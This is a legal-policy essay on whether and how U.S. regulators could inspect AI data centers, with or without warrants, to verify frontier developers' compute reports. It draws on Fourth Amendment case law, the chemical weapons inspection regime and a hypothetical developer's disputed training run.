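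Justice Tom Clark, dissenting in both cases, feared that occupants would start refusing inspections. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants had turned inspectors away on 2,540 of 16,171 visits, or about one in six. In San Francisco, where refusal was a crime, inspectors met fewer than ten refusals in a year. Clark's worry was serious for cities that inspected tens of thousands of buildings, but it matters much less for data centers. If Commerce made 20 visits a year and one provider in six refused, Commerce would need three or four warrants.

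The closest precedent for a compute inspection is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In 1975, a federal workplace-safety inspector came to an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho without a warrant. He told the company's president, who asked to see one, that the business had come up in the agency's selection process and that no one had complained about it. The safety law let inspectors enter workplaces "without delay", but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that Congress could not authorize such entries without a warrant or its equivalent, because inspectors in the field would then have almost complete discretion over whom to search and when.

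Under the ruling, an inspector can still look at anything the public can see, and employees can still report what they observe at work. A technician at Northfield's cloud provider could therefore tell Commerce how many machines were in the hall, and Commerce could use that information without having entered the data center.

### Two grounds for a warrant

Under *Barlow's*, an agency can justify an administrative warrant with specific evidence of a violation. The evidence does not have to meet the standard for a criminal search. In workplace safety, it is often an employee's complaint. For a compute report, it could be an invoice that does not match the report, a tip from an engineer, or shipping records for chips the company never declared.

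The agency can also justify the warrant without evidence against the company by showing that it chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria. *Camara*'s examples for housing are the time since the last inspection, the type of building and the condition of the area. *Barlow's* adds the number of employees in each industry and how often the agency wants to visit.

In *Camara*, the Court gave three reasons for allowing area inspections without individual suspicion. The public and the courts had long accepted such inspections. No other method would find enough of the dangers, since faulty wiring, for example, isn't visible from the street. And the inspections were not personal or aimed at finding evidence of crime, so they invaded privacy less than a police search would. The second reason applies well to compute inspections, because a chip's serial number isn't visible from outside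 the building. The first is weaker because data center inspections have no long history, and the third is weaker because an inspection could reveal that a company knowingly made a false report to a federal agency, which is a crime.

Justice John Paul Stevens objected in *Barlow's* that the Constitution requires probable cause for a warrant, and random selection gives no reason to suspect anybody. He would have dropped the warrant requirement and asked only whether the inspection program was reasonable. His argument is historically strong, because the framers worried most about overly broad warrants. But a warrant based on a plan still prevents an official from sending inspectors to a company he dislikes and calling it routine, provided the judge sees the plan and checks that the company was selected according to it.

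In Barlow's case, the Labor Department told the district judge that the visit was part of an inspection program, but it did not describe the program or explain why Barlow's business fell within it. Commerce should attach its inspection plan and the record of the draw that selected the site to every warrant application. It should also list the documents it wants to see, because the Supreme Court rejected the Labor Department's view that inspectors could, without a warrant, review any record directly related to the inspection.

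### Keeping the element of surprise

The government argued in *Barlow's* that a company could hide violations while the inspector sought a warrant. The Court answered that an inspector can request one without telling the company (*ex parte*) and then return unannounced.

It is less clear whether the agency can get the warrant before its first visit. Under *Camara*, officials should normally ask for consent first, unless someone has complained or they have another good reason to enter at once. In *See*, the Court left the question open for businesses because surprise may be crucial to inspecting them. The Labor Department instructed inspectors in its 1972 manual to get a warrant in advance if they expected a refusal, but it dropped this instruction from a later edition. The Court suggested in *Barlow's* that the department could adopt a regulation allowing *ex parte* warrants. Commerce should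 adopt a similar regulation before it needs such a warrant.

In Barlow's case, the department used a procedure that gave the company notice and a hearing. It got its order on December 30, 110 days after the inspector's first visit in September, which is longer than Northfield's entire 90-day training run.

### How the chemical weapons law handles refusal

The closest American precedent for sending technical inspectors into private commercial sites is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Congress passed it to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans chemical weapons. The treaty also lets an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visit ordinary factories to check what they have declared. BIS, the Commerce bureau that proposed the 2024 compute rule, leads these visits and escorts the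 foreign inspectors. It had completed 100 industry inspections by early 2009, according to an archived BIS page.

Although the act treats routine inspections and those prompted by accusations differently, the government must first ask the company's permission for either. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the company may refuse "for any reason or no reason". It has four hours to decide, according to BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. Another section makes it unlawful to willfully refuse an inspection that the act authorizes. The two provisions are consistent if a company may refuse only until a judge issues a warrant.

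If a chemical plant refuses a routine inspection, BIS seeks an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if the government swears to certain facts, including that the plant has to report data, that the inspection has a permitted purpose, and that the visit will not exceed the yearly limits. The government must also list the areas and documents to be searched and the earliest and latest dates of the inspection. For plants that make large amounts of the less dangerous listed chemicals, it must show that the OPCW selected the site randomly, with weights for geography and for what is known about each site. These requirements are essentially a checklist version of the neutral plan from *Barlow's*.

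Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a challenge inspection begins when another country suspects a violation. It can take place anywhere in the United States, including at an undeclared building. If the owner refuses, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) helps the Justice Department seek a criminal search warrant, according to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. To get the warrant, the government must show probable cause that someone has violated the act that implements the convention.

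Congress therefore required more proof for an inspection based on an accusation than *Barlow's* does, since *Barlow's* would let an agency with specific evidence use an administrative warrant. No country had requested a challenge inspection of another by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), so nobody knows how well the stricter procedure works.

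Several details of these inspections would suit data centers. *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, from BIS, describes the material balance that inspectors use to check the most closely watched industrial chemicals. The opening stock plus the amount produced should equal transfers plus the closing stock, and the company has to explain any difference. Compute accounting applies the same idea to chip-hours. Everything the inspectors read stays on site unless the company agrees otherwise. The act also generally bars inspectors from seeing financial, pricing, personnel and research data, unless the treaty requires access.

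The notice periods for chemical plant inspections would not suit data centers, where an engineer can delete a scheduler log in a minute. Some chemical plants get 120 hours' warning, but production equipment and inventories are hard to disguise in five days, and samples may still reveal a banned chemical.

### A neutral plan for data centers

The outline below borrows from the chemical law but requires less notice before an inspection. It assumes that Commerce keeps a register of 60 large AI data centers.

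| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sites | Every registered site whose chips have a combined peak speed above 10^19 operations per second, whoever owns them |
| Selection | A random draw, with higher odds for sites with more chips or a longer time since the last visit; an office that does not investigate companies makes the draw and keeps a sealed, dated record |
| Frequency | 20 visits a year in total; no more than two routine visits to any site |
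| Entry | Inspectors ask for consent on arrival; if the operator refuses, they seek an *ex parte* warrant the same day |
| Duration | Up to 48 hours, unless the operator agrees to more |
| Machines | Inspectors may count racks, check a random sample of serial numbers, follow network cables, and ask the operator's staff to power on a chip and confirm its identity |
| Records | The chip inventory, maintenance and shipping records, and the list of which customer had which chips since the start of the previous year |
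| Off limits | Model weights, training data, source code, customers' messages and prices |
| Results | The operator sees the draft findings and can respond before Commerce makes them final |

The threshold in BIS's 2024 proposal, 10^20 operations per second, would not cover a building that held only Northfield's 40,000 chips, which reach 4 × 10^19. The plan's threshold of 10^19 covers a site with 10,000 such chips.

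If every site were equally likely to be inspected, each would have a one-in-three chance of a visit in a given year and a 70% chance of at least one visit over three years. But inspectors would make only about five visits during a 90-day training run, so they would have about an 8% chance of visiting a particular site during the run. Most visits would come too late for inspectors to see the training itself, so they would often be checking records instead. The plan should therefore require operators to keep records of who used each chip.

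It also covers only registered sites. Commerce would need specific evidence, such as a tip or a satellite image, to enter an undeclared building.

### What random inspections achieve

The best evidence on random inspections comes from workplace safety. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency inspected at random with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or the companies' chances of survival.

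The agency randomly chose which companies to inspect, so the result is much more convincing than a comparison of companies it suspected with companies it did not. The result shows that an inspection without prior suspicion can change what a business does, and it weakens the argument that such inspections must be ruinously disruptive.

The study does not show that random inspections catch companies that lie. An employer that learns of a workplace hazard often has its own reasons to fix it, but a developer that understates its compute already knows the truth and gains from hiding it. The 9.4% figure also leaves out the general effect of the threat of inspection, because the workplaces in the comparison group faced the same threat. That effect may be the main benefit for compute reports, since a company that knows inspectors might count its chips has a reason to report the right number.

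### Who can say yes in a shared building?

Three parties often have some claim to the same room in a data center. A landlord may own the building, a cloud operator may lease the halls and own the machines, and a customer like Northfield may rent time on them. Inspectors need consent from whoever controls the space or thing they want to examine.

In *Camara*, the building's manager let the inspectors into the public parts of the building, but the city did not argue that this permission allowed them to inspect Camara's own rooms. The Court cited earlier cases in which the police could not rely on a hotel clerk's permission to search a guest's room, or a landlord's to search a tenant's house.

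The landlord could therefore let Commerce inspectors into the lobby, the loading dock and any electrical plant the landlord runs itself. It could not let them into a hall it had leased to the cloud operator, even if it kept a spare key for emergencies.

The cloud operator could probably consent to inspectors entering its halls to count the chips and trace the cables, because it owns and repairs the equipment and Northfield has never been inside. A contract with Northfield might require the operator to resist such requests, but breaching it would more likely give Northfield a claim for damages than invalidate the consent.

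The answer changes if Northfield owns its servers and keeps them in a locked cage. Then it controls the cage, and neither of the other companies can open it for inspectors. It changes again if inspectors want to read what is stored on the rented machines. The operator can show that a server is switched on without giving anyone permission to open Northfield's files. (Records that the operator itself keeps about its customers raise a separate question.)

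The chemical rules treat shared sites similarly. BIS draws a plant's boundary around what one operator runs, regardless of who owns the land, and looks at who is responsible for budgets and production. The government must send written notice to both the owner and the operator. But BIS's regulations accept consent from an "owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge", and the person who signs vouches for their own authority. A compute law should specify who can consent to inspection of each part of a site. Otherwise inspectors could seek consent from whichever party is most likely to agree, and a court might later exclude what they found.

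Many operators would probably prefer a warrant even if they had nothing to hide, because they could then tell customers that they had to let the inspectors in.

### Using an inspection for something else

An administrative warrant is easier to get than a criminal warrant because the inspection is supposed to serve a regulatory purpose. If officials use an administrative warrant to gather evidence for a prosecution, they avoid the stricter rules meant to protect suspects. Under the Supreme Court's leading opinion in *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), a case about a house fire, officials could use an administrative warrant if their main purpose was to find the cause of the fire, but they needed a criminal warrant if it was to find evidence of arson.

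A federal court in Texas applied a stricter version of this idea in 2025. The government sought an administrative warrant for immigration agents to search locked rooms at a business, seize people who were in the country unlawfully and investigate whether the company made a practice of hiring them. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused on May 27. Arnold & Porter's *People Are Not Documents* (2025) sets out his three reasons: the search was "inherently criminal" because the owners could face criminal penalties; administrative warrants are for examining documents and hazards, not for finding people; and the request was so broad it amounted to a general warrant. He denied a second, similar application on June 9.

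Two federal appeals courts had allowed warrants of this type. In *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo* (1981), the D.C. Circuit accepted one for a restaurant raid because it regarded the search as neither a safety inspection nor a criminal investigation. The court required only enough detail to keep officers from having unlimited discretion. The Ninth Circuit followed in *International Molders' v. Nelson* (1986). Edison pointed out that when the D.C. Circuit ruled, employers faced no penalty for hiring unauthorized workers. Congress introduced civil and criminal penalties in November 1986. He also thought *Blackie's* was wrong when it was decided.

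Edison's first reason would be a problem for Commerce if other judges adopted it, because a false compute report can also be a crime. But it is hard to reconcile with *Camara*, where the Court noted that cities enforced fire, health and housing codes through criminal penalties and still approved warrants on the lower standard. If a possible prosecution were enough to rule out an administrative warrant, few regulatory inspections would qualify for one. His other two reasons are easier to defend, but Commerce can avoid both. Its inspectors would be counting equipment rather than seizing people, and its application could name the halls and records it wanted to inspect.

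A warrant to search a shared data center can still be too broad. According to Inside Privacy, Edison compared the immigration request to geofence warrants, which demand information about every phone in an area and which the federal appeals court covering Texas had rejected. A warrant to open every customer's files in a building, in the hope of finding one undeclared training run, would be much like a geofence warrant.

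Congress can also limit who joins an inspection. The chemical weapons act bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace-safety agency from the inspection teams, according to the U.S. Code, so a company that admits treaty inspectors does not also face an unannounced pollution inspection. The act requires an FBI agent to accompany each team, presumably to watch the foreign inspectors. A compute law with no foreign inspectors would not need an agent, and leaving the FBI out would make it easier to defend the visits as regulatory.

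### Northfield's provider refuses

Suppose Northfield's 40,000 chips are in a Texas building that its cloud provider leases and runs. Commerce wants to know whether 15,000 of them really did other work during the 90 days. The provider refuses to let inspectors in.

Commerce has a good case for an administrative warrant based on specific evidence. In its affidavit, Commerce could compare Northfield's report with the invoices and explain why the extra chips could have taken the model over 10^26 operations. It should also acknowledge that lower utilization or other work might explain the difference. The evidence is strong enough even with these innocent explanations included, and omitting them would make the application easier to attack later.

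The provider should not be able to defeat the warrant by arguing that it is not the company under suspicion. The Supreme Court ruled in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that even in a criminal case, police can search the premises of someone who has done nothing wrong if there is probable cause to believe that evidence is there.

If training ended months ago, a better objection is that a chip count would come too late. Commerce should ask for evidence in the building that is still relevant to the dispute: the network layout during the run, maintenance records showing when anyone changed it, and the provider's list of which customer had which machines. If Commerce needs only the list, a judge may reasonably ask why it did not send a subpoena.

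Commerce could instead wait for the site to come up in the random draw. It would need no evidence against Northfield, but by the plan's numbers it might wait years. Commerce must not rig the draw. If officials picked the site because they suspected Northfield and then called the choice random, the warrant would rest on a false statement, which the provider might later prove. The sealed record also protects Commerce, which can use it to prove that a genuine draw took place before anyone had seen the invoices.

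Once Northfield receives a subpoena, it knows that Commerce has doubts, so a later inspection will not surprise it. If Commerce fears that someone will destroy records, it should get the warrant *ex parte* and serve the subpoena the morning the inspectors arrive. Northfield's engineers could still delete their own logs from another state, but they could not access the provider's inventory or recable the hall.

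If Commerce believes that Northfield's finance chief knowingly signed a false report, and its main aim becomes proving that crime, it should stop using administrative warrants and refer the case to the Justice Department, which would need a criminal warrant. Under *Clifford*, prosecutors could use the inspectors' earlier findings to apply for that warrant, as long as the inspection was a genuine check of the report.

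## Could frontier AI be treated as a closely regulated industry?

Courts probably would not treat frontier AI as a closely regulated industry under today's laws. The Supreme Court has recognized only four such industries, and no American law has ever let inspectors enter an AI company unannounced. If a court did put AI data centers in that category, officials could inspect them without a warrant as long as the inspection program met certain conditions, and Northfield's provider could no longer keep Commerce out by demanding one. Congress could improve the government's chances considerably by passing a detailed licensing law. The government would still have to show that getting a warrant would make the inspections ineffective, which is hard to do when there are few sites to visit and a judge can issue the warrant without telling the company.

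### Liquor, guns, mines and junkyards

The exception began with *Colonnade Catering* (1970), a case the government lost. A federal tax agent who was a guest at a party noticed a possible liquor-tax violation by the caterer. Agents later asked the company's president to open a locked storeroom. When he refused, one of them broke the lock, and they took bottles they suspected had been illegally refilled. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the whole line of cases in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024) and explained why history mattered. England and the colonies had let officials inspect liquor businesses without a warrant, and Congress did the same in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment. Congress could therefore authorize such inspections. The caterer still won because the statute only fined people who refused entry and did not allow agents to break in.

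*Biswell* (1972) added firearms to the closely regulated industries. A police officer and a Treasury agent visited a pawnshop whose owner had a federal license to sell sporting weapons. The agent told the owner that the law required no warrant, so the owner unlocked his gun storeroom, where the agent found two sawed-off rifles that the owner was not licensed to possess. Gun regulation had a shorter history than liquor regulation, and the Court relied on other reasons. Inspections help keep guns traceable. A gun dealer who expects a visit can move the guns, whereas building-code violations are hard to hide or fix quickly. The dealer had also accepted a federal license knowing that inspections came with it, and the government sent him a copy of the rules every year.

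*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) upheld warrantless inspections of stone quarries, an industry Congress had regulated for only 15 years. The mine-safety law required at least four inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines, all without notice. The government sued after a quarry company's president turned an inspector away. The Court ruled for the government because the regulation was pervasive and regular, which mattered more than its age. If age were the only test, the Court added, Congress could never authorize warrantless inspections of a new industry such as nuclear power, however dangerous it was. That remark is the most useful passage in these cases for arguing that AI companies can be inspected without a warrant, although the Court was not deciding a nuclear case.

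The last of the four is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police visited a Brooklyn junkyard and asked for its license and "police book", in which state law required the owner, Burger, to record vehicles and parts. He had neither. The officers copied down identification numbers, found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen, and arrested him. New York's highest court ruled that the law merely gave the police a convenient way to search for stolen property. The Supreme Court disagreed. The law required a license, a fee, detailed records and a registration number on every part sold, with criminal penalties for violations. It was less than ten years old, but the Court regarded car dismantling as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York City and Brooklyn had inspected without warrants for at least 140 years. The Court also counted 38 similar laws in other states.

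Justice William Brennan objected in his *New York v. Burger* dissent that if the junkyard was closely regulated, so were most businesses in New York City. The LSU Law Center notes beside its copy of the case that New York's highest court rejected the warrant exception in 1992 under the state constitution. A New York agency might therefore need a warrant to inspect an AI company even where a federal agency did not.

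### What takes the place of a warrant

Being closely regulated does not by itself make a business open to inspection at any time. Under *Burger*, a warrantless inspection program must also meet three requirements:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to further the regulation.
3. The program is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

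To meet the third requirement, a statute must do what a warrant does, which is to tell the owner that the search is lawful and how far it may go, and to limit the inspector's discretion. A statute can do this if it makes owners aware that inspectors will come periodically for specific purposes, and if it limits the time, place and scope of the visits. The programs the Court upheld did this in different ways, but the Los Angeles hotel ordinance in *Patel* did not.

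| | Mines (*Dewey*) | Junkyards (*Burger*) | Hotels (*Patel*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces inspection | Every mine | Vehicle dismantlers | Any hotel an officer picks |
| How often | At least four times a year underground, twice on the surface | On a regular basis | No rule |
| When | Without notice | Business hours | If possible, when least disruptive |
| What inspectors check | Specific safety standards | Records, vehicles and parts | The guest register |
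| If the owner refuses | The government must ask a court for an order | Criminal penalties, fines or loss of license | Arrest on the spot |
| Supreme Court's decision | Constitutional | Constitutional | Unconstitutional |

### How *Patel* narrowed the exception

In *Los Angeles v. Patel*, the city argued that it did not have to give hotels precompliance review because they were closely regulated. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, partly because hotels were unlike the industries it had recognized as closely regulated in the previous 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The Court found that hotels, unlike those industries, did not pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". It said that criminals could misuse practically any commercial premises, including hotels.

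The city pointed to its many rules for hotels, which had to hold a license, collect taxes, post their rates and meet sanitary standards. But every business in Los Angeles needs a license, and even a rule specific to hotels, such as one requiring clean linen for each new guest, does not give an owner reason to expect a search. Old laws that required inns to accept travelers did not support the city's case either, because they were different from laws that let officials search inns without a warrant.

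The city's hotel inspection scheme also failed two of *Burger*'s requirements. The city had not shown that warrantless inspections were necessary, and its ordinance did not limit which hotels the police could inspect or how often. According to Little, the decision appeared to restrict the earlier doctrine. It certainly made danger more important. The Tenth Circuit cites a leading treatise for the point that, before *Patel*, lawyers commonly assumed that the expectations of people entering the industry mattered, rather than the harm it might do.

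"Danger" covers all four industries only if it is read broadly. Ordinary mining work can kill people, but junkyards were on the list because they were the main market for stolen cars and parts, and a gun shop is dangerous mostly because of what customers do with the guns. An AI developer therefore could not escape the exception just by showing that its model would cause harm only if someone misused it.

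### How lower courts have applied it since

Scott Johnson trains other people's bird dogs on the Kansas homestead where he lives with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. State law lets inspectors arrive without notice and charges $200 if nobody makes the premises available within 30 minutes. The couple sued, and in June 2024 the Tenth Circuit revived their Fourth Amendment claim after a trial court had dismissed it. The appeals court listed four factors for deciding whether an industry is closely regulated:

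- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry;
- how extensive and intrusive the regulation is;
- whether other jurisdictions have similar rules;
- whether the industry would threaten public welfare if nobody regulated it.

The court gave little weight to Kansas's 33 years of warrantless kennel inspections, compared with the 140 years for junk shops. The state's detailed rules on housing, feeding and exercise helped its case. The court then looked at other states' laws to decide whether such rules gave kennel owners reason to expect unannounced visits. It found that 34 states had laws on pet businesses. Of these, 20 covered boarding or training kennels, and only nine seemed to allow unannounced, warrantless inspections of those kennels for reasons other than initial licensing or a complaint. The court sent the case back to the trial court for more evidence.

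The result depended heavily on how the court defined the industry. Kansas wanted to treat all businesses that house animals as one industry, but the court considered boarding and training kennels separately, partly because dog owners already have a strong interest in how a trainer treats their animals. It cited a Fifth Circuit decision on vessel tracking that distinguished charter boats from commercial fishing. But a business with an unusual feature does not always get its own category. In *Calzone v. Olson* (2019), a rancher who used a dump truck only for his ranch still belonged to the trucking industry, because his truck posed the same risks to other drivers and to the roads.

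Appeals courts disagree about whether an industry must be dangerous to count as closely regulated. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor, while the Eighth seems to require it. The Tenth Circuit thinks danger can also help the government's case, because a serious new threat can make up for a short history of regulation.

Courts that extended the exception after *Patel* relied on specific evidence of harm. In *Club Madonna v. City of Miami Beach* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit applied it to adult entertainment after the city had linked the clubs to human trafficking and found widespread use of fake identification. In 2016, the Seventh Circuit applied it to commercial trucking, citing warnings in Congress going back to 1935, when drivers were working shifts of 18 to 20 hours. The Fifth Circuit refused to apply it to doctors despite medicine's many rules and licensing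 requirements, and the Third Circuit refused to apply it to pornography.

### *Wheely v. New York*

Wheely, a chauffeur service, is now testing in court how far the exception applies to business data. New York City requires black-car companies to report every trip to its Taxi and Limousine Commission each month, including the driver, the vehicle, and the time and place of each pickup and drop-off. According to Wheely's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026), coordinates in the required format are accurate to about three feet. A company that files late or inaccurate reports can be fined $100 to $500 per violation and have its license suspended.

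Wheely sued in February 2026 and lost on April 10. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the industry was closely regulated and that the reporting rules met *Burger*'s requirements. She added that even if it were not, companies could get precompliance review by suing the city in state court. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that she also rejected Wheely's claims under the First Amendment and the Stored Communications Act. Wheely appealed to the Second Circuit. One of its judges briefly paused enforcement in April, but on May 28 a panel refused to block the rules during the appeal. *Privacy 'an asymmetrical risk' for the rich* (Giannotti, 2026) reports that the appeal was still pending in early August and that Wheely's chief executive said he would take the case to the Supreme Court if necessary.

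The city says it needs the data to prevent tired driving and protect passengers. McMahon reasoned that passengers entrust their safety to drivers they don't know. Wheely replies that hotel guests also entrust their safety to strangers, and that black cars and similar services drew only 0.68 complaints per 100,000 trips in 2025.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that if a large number of rules is enough to make an industry closely regulated, the result is a "death spiral" in which each new rule reduces a company's right to object to the next. That is a serious problem with McMahon's approach, but the Chamber goes too far in asking for "something like hundreds of years" of close regulation. Quarries had 15 years of federal regulation, and New York's junkyard law was less than ten years old. The Chamber concedes that a long history may be unnecessary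 where the need for warrantless inspections is especially urgent, as it was with guns.

If the Second Circuit accepts that a decade of mandatory reporting helps make an industry closely regulated, a compute-reporting law that Congress passed in 2027 could help justify warrantless inspections by 2037. If the court rules for the city only because Wheely could have sued in state court, the case will add little to the law on closely regulated industries.

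### The case for and against frontier developers

Under the Tenth Circuit's factors, the government's best argument is that frontier AI is dangerous. Legislators wrote the new state laws and the federal bills because they fear that the most advanced AI models could help people build biological weapons, carry out major cyberattacks or escape their developers' control. Anthropic's own draft bill covers the same risks. A developer that lobbies for such a law would have trouble arguing in court that its industry is no more dangerous than hotels. *Dewey* also seems to mean that a dangerous new industry can count as closely regulated without a long history of regulation.

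The government could add that the thresholds in the California and New York AI laws exclude nearly all companies, whereas the hotel rules in *Patel* were similar to rules for many other businesses. Any company that starts a training run of 10^26 operations will have lawyers who know about the AI laws. Training records are also more like guns than faulty wiring, because they can be deleted as quickly as a gun can be hidden.

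Northfield's lawyers would answer that no state or federal law has ever authorized warrantless inspections of AI developers. The Tenth Circuit gave little weight to 33 years of inspections, and AI developers have had none. The existing laws ask mainly for public documents and incident reports. A duty to publish a safety plan, like a hotel's duty to change the sheets, doesn't warn a company to expect surprise searches. Only three states have these laws, compared with the 38 that the Court counted in *Burger* besides New York.

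Developers could also challenge the evidence of danger. The Fifth Circuit refused to treat charter boats as a threat merely because overfishing by the wider industry could do harm. Northfield could likewise demand evidence about models trained with roughly 10^26 operations, rather than about AI in general. It could also argue that an operation count is a rough measure of danger, since even supporters of compute thresholds accept that some large models are harmless.

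Northfield has the better argument under current law. A court might well accept that frontier AI is dangerous enough to make up for its short history, but frontier AI lacks the dense and detailed regulation that governs nuclear power, the Court's example of a dangerous new industry. Congress could enact such regulation.

Unlike a larger rival, Northfield could also argue that it never knowingly entered a closely regulated industry, because it reported that its model used 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Congress could address this by requiring companies to register at a much lower level, such as 10^25 operations, and making registered companies subject to inspection. Northfield would then know that inspectors might come even if its own count was correct.

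### The case for and against data centers

The government could argue that it would be regulating the chips in data centers rather than the buildings. Large training runs need thousands of advanced chips, which have serial numbers and are already subject to export controls. In *Biswell*, the Court valued gun inspections because they kept weapons in regular, traceable channels, and inspections would do much the same for chips. Warrantless inspections can also focus on particular equipment at a business. In 1990, the Tenth Circuit upheld them for underground gasoline tanks, partly because federal law already regulated gasoline dealers heavily.

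The provider has a strong argument that data centers are not closely regulated. They process payrolls, store hospital records, stream films and run online shops. Like a hotel, a data center rents space to many customers, and someone may misuse it, but the building is not inherently dangerous. Electrical codes, building permits and tax rules apply to all sorts of businesses, so if they made data centers closely regulated, most warehouses and factories would be closely regulated too.

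The government would do better to define the industry as sites that hold very large clusters of AI chips, such as those with a combined peak speed above 10^19 operations per second. A bank's server room would then fall outside the law. Northfield's provider could still argue for a narrower category, because a cloud company that serves many customers may never have trained a model of its own. The provider would probably win today, because no American law gives operators of large AI clusters duties as detailed as those of mine owners and gun dealers. The case for treating the provider as dangerous also depends almost entirely on what its customers do.

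### Why not get a warrant?

Even if Congress solved these problems, Commerce would have to show under *Burger* that warrantless inspections were necessary. It would argue that a provider could move chips or change cables while inspectors sought a warrant. Congress accepted a similar argument when it wrote the mine-safety law, and the Court deferred to Congress's judgment in *Dewey*.

In *Patel*, however, the Court rejected the claim that hotels would falsify their registers if officers had to wait, saying that the city could make the same claim about any record-keeping rule. Officers could get a warrant without telling the hotel or guard the register. Even with about 2,000 hotels in Los Angeles, the Court saw no sign that the police would need such measures for the vast majority of spot checks. Under the plan for 20 visits a year among 60 AI data centers, Commerce would need only three or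 four warrants a year even if one operator in six refused, and a judge would reasonably ask why it could not get them.

The risk that someone will delete the logs does little for Commerce's case for warrantless inspection either, because engineers can delete them remotely whether or not inspectors have a warrant. Warrantless entry is most useful for preventing changes to the equipment, but a provider would struggle to make large changes, such as recabling a hall of 40,000 chips, in the few hours Commerce might need to get a warrant.

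The exception could also create more work for Commerce. When it relies on warrants, Commerce can choose sites by lottery. But in *Dewey* the Court warned that warrantless inspections may be objectionable if they are so random or infrequent that an owner has no real expectation of one. A one-in-three chance of a visit each year might not be regular enough. Commerce would be safer inspecting all 60 sites at least once a year, on dates it kept secret. That would avoid three or four warrant applications but raise the number of inspections from 20 to at least 60 a year.

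### What a licensing law would change

A licensing law would be the most promising way to make frontier AI a closely regulated industry. In *Biswell*, the gun dealer's license mattered because he had accepted it knowing that inspections came with it. A license alone would not be enough, since Los Angeles hotels and doctors have been licensed without being closely regulated. The law would also have to regulate the activity that inspectors check. A license for large training runs could require the developer to keep scheduler logs, declare every site it used, record its utilization and follow published rules on counting operations. Northfield would then know what inspectors would check.

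The MONITOR Act's requirement of government approval before release would help less. Developers would know to expect the government to evaluate a finished model, but cloud providers would not necessarily expect anyone to count their chips. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put evaluators inside companies would help more, because developers would have reason to expect a regular government presence.

Congress cannot make an industry closely regulated just by declaring it so, because any inspection law could then be used to justify itself. In *Patel*, the Court said the city "wisely refrains" from arguing that the hotel ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. In its pornography case, the Third Circuit doubted that a government could reduce a company's expectation of privacy just by ordering inspections, particularly if the industry existed long before the order.

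Courts give weight to Congress's explanation of why an industry is dangerous. In *Dewey*, the Court treated the inclusion of quarries in a law about dangerous work as equivalent to a finding that quarrying was dangerous. An AI law should therefore include specific findings, supported by test evidence, about what models above the threshold can do, and explain why a false compute report would make the danger worse. The law should also impose substantial duties that would make sense without the inspection clause. Once the government has shown that the industry is closely regulated, a clear schedule and scope in the inspection clause help to meet *Burger*'s third requirement.

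If Congress acts soon, a court may be more willing to accept new rules for large language models than it would be after 20 years without inspections. The Third Circuit was most skeptical about rules for industries that had long existed without them, and large language models are a recent business.

### Consent as a condition of a license

Congress could instead try to avoid the question by making every applicant for a license agree to inspections. Kansas did this with kennels. Under its law, applying for a license "shall conclusively be deemed" consent to inspection, and an owner who refuses an inspection can lose the license. The Tenth Circuit still sent the case back for a decision on whether the kennels were closely regulated, which suggests the consent clause did not settle the matter by itself.

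The general rule against unconstitutional conditions limits such clauses. A government may not demand that someone give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit unless the demand is closely related to the purpose of the benefit and reasonable in scope. Without this limit, any government could abolish the warrant requirement for any business that needed a license. In the chemical weapons law, Congress forbade the government to make anyone waive a constitutional right for the treaty's purposes as a condition of receiving a federal contract or other benefit.

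A narrow condition would have a better chance, such as requiring Northfield to let inspectors examine its scheduler logs twice a year in return for a license to run very large training jobs. Those inspections would be closely related to the license, because the license depends on counting operations. A clause letting inspectors read anything on the company's computers at any time would lack that close connection. The law should also let Northfield put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before losing the license, since losing permission to train would be a far heavier penalty for an AI developer than the fine that the Los Angeles hotels faced.

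Colorado and Iowa take a more cautious approach to kennels. Both require a license, but their inspectors still need the owner's consent or an administrative warrant. An AI law could do the same, and most companies would probably consent, because a company that depends on Commerce's goodwill for its next license has a strong reason to do so.

However, Northfield's consent would not bind its provider. Congress could license the provider separately or require licensed developers to rent only from providers that had agreed to inspections. The second approach would need fewer licenses but have no effect on a provider that served only unlicensed customers.

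### Resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has stationed inspectors at them since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. These resident inspectors work at the plant every day, walking through the control room, watching safety tests and reading the operators' logs. NRC rules require the company running the plant to give them office space and, once they have met the security and safety requirements, the same immediate access that regular employees have. The company's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC also limits how long each inspector can stay at one plant, to keep inspectors from becoming too close to the people they oversee.

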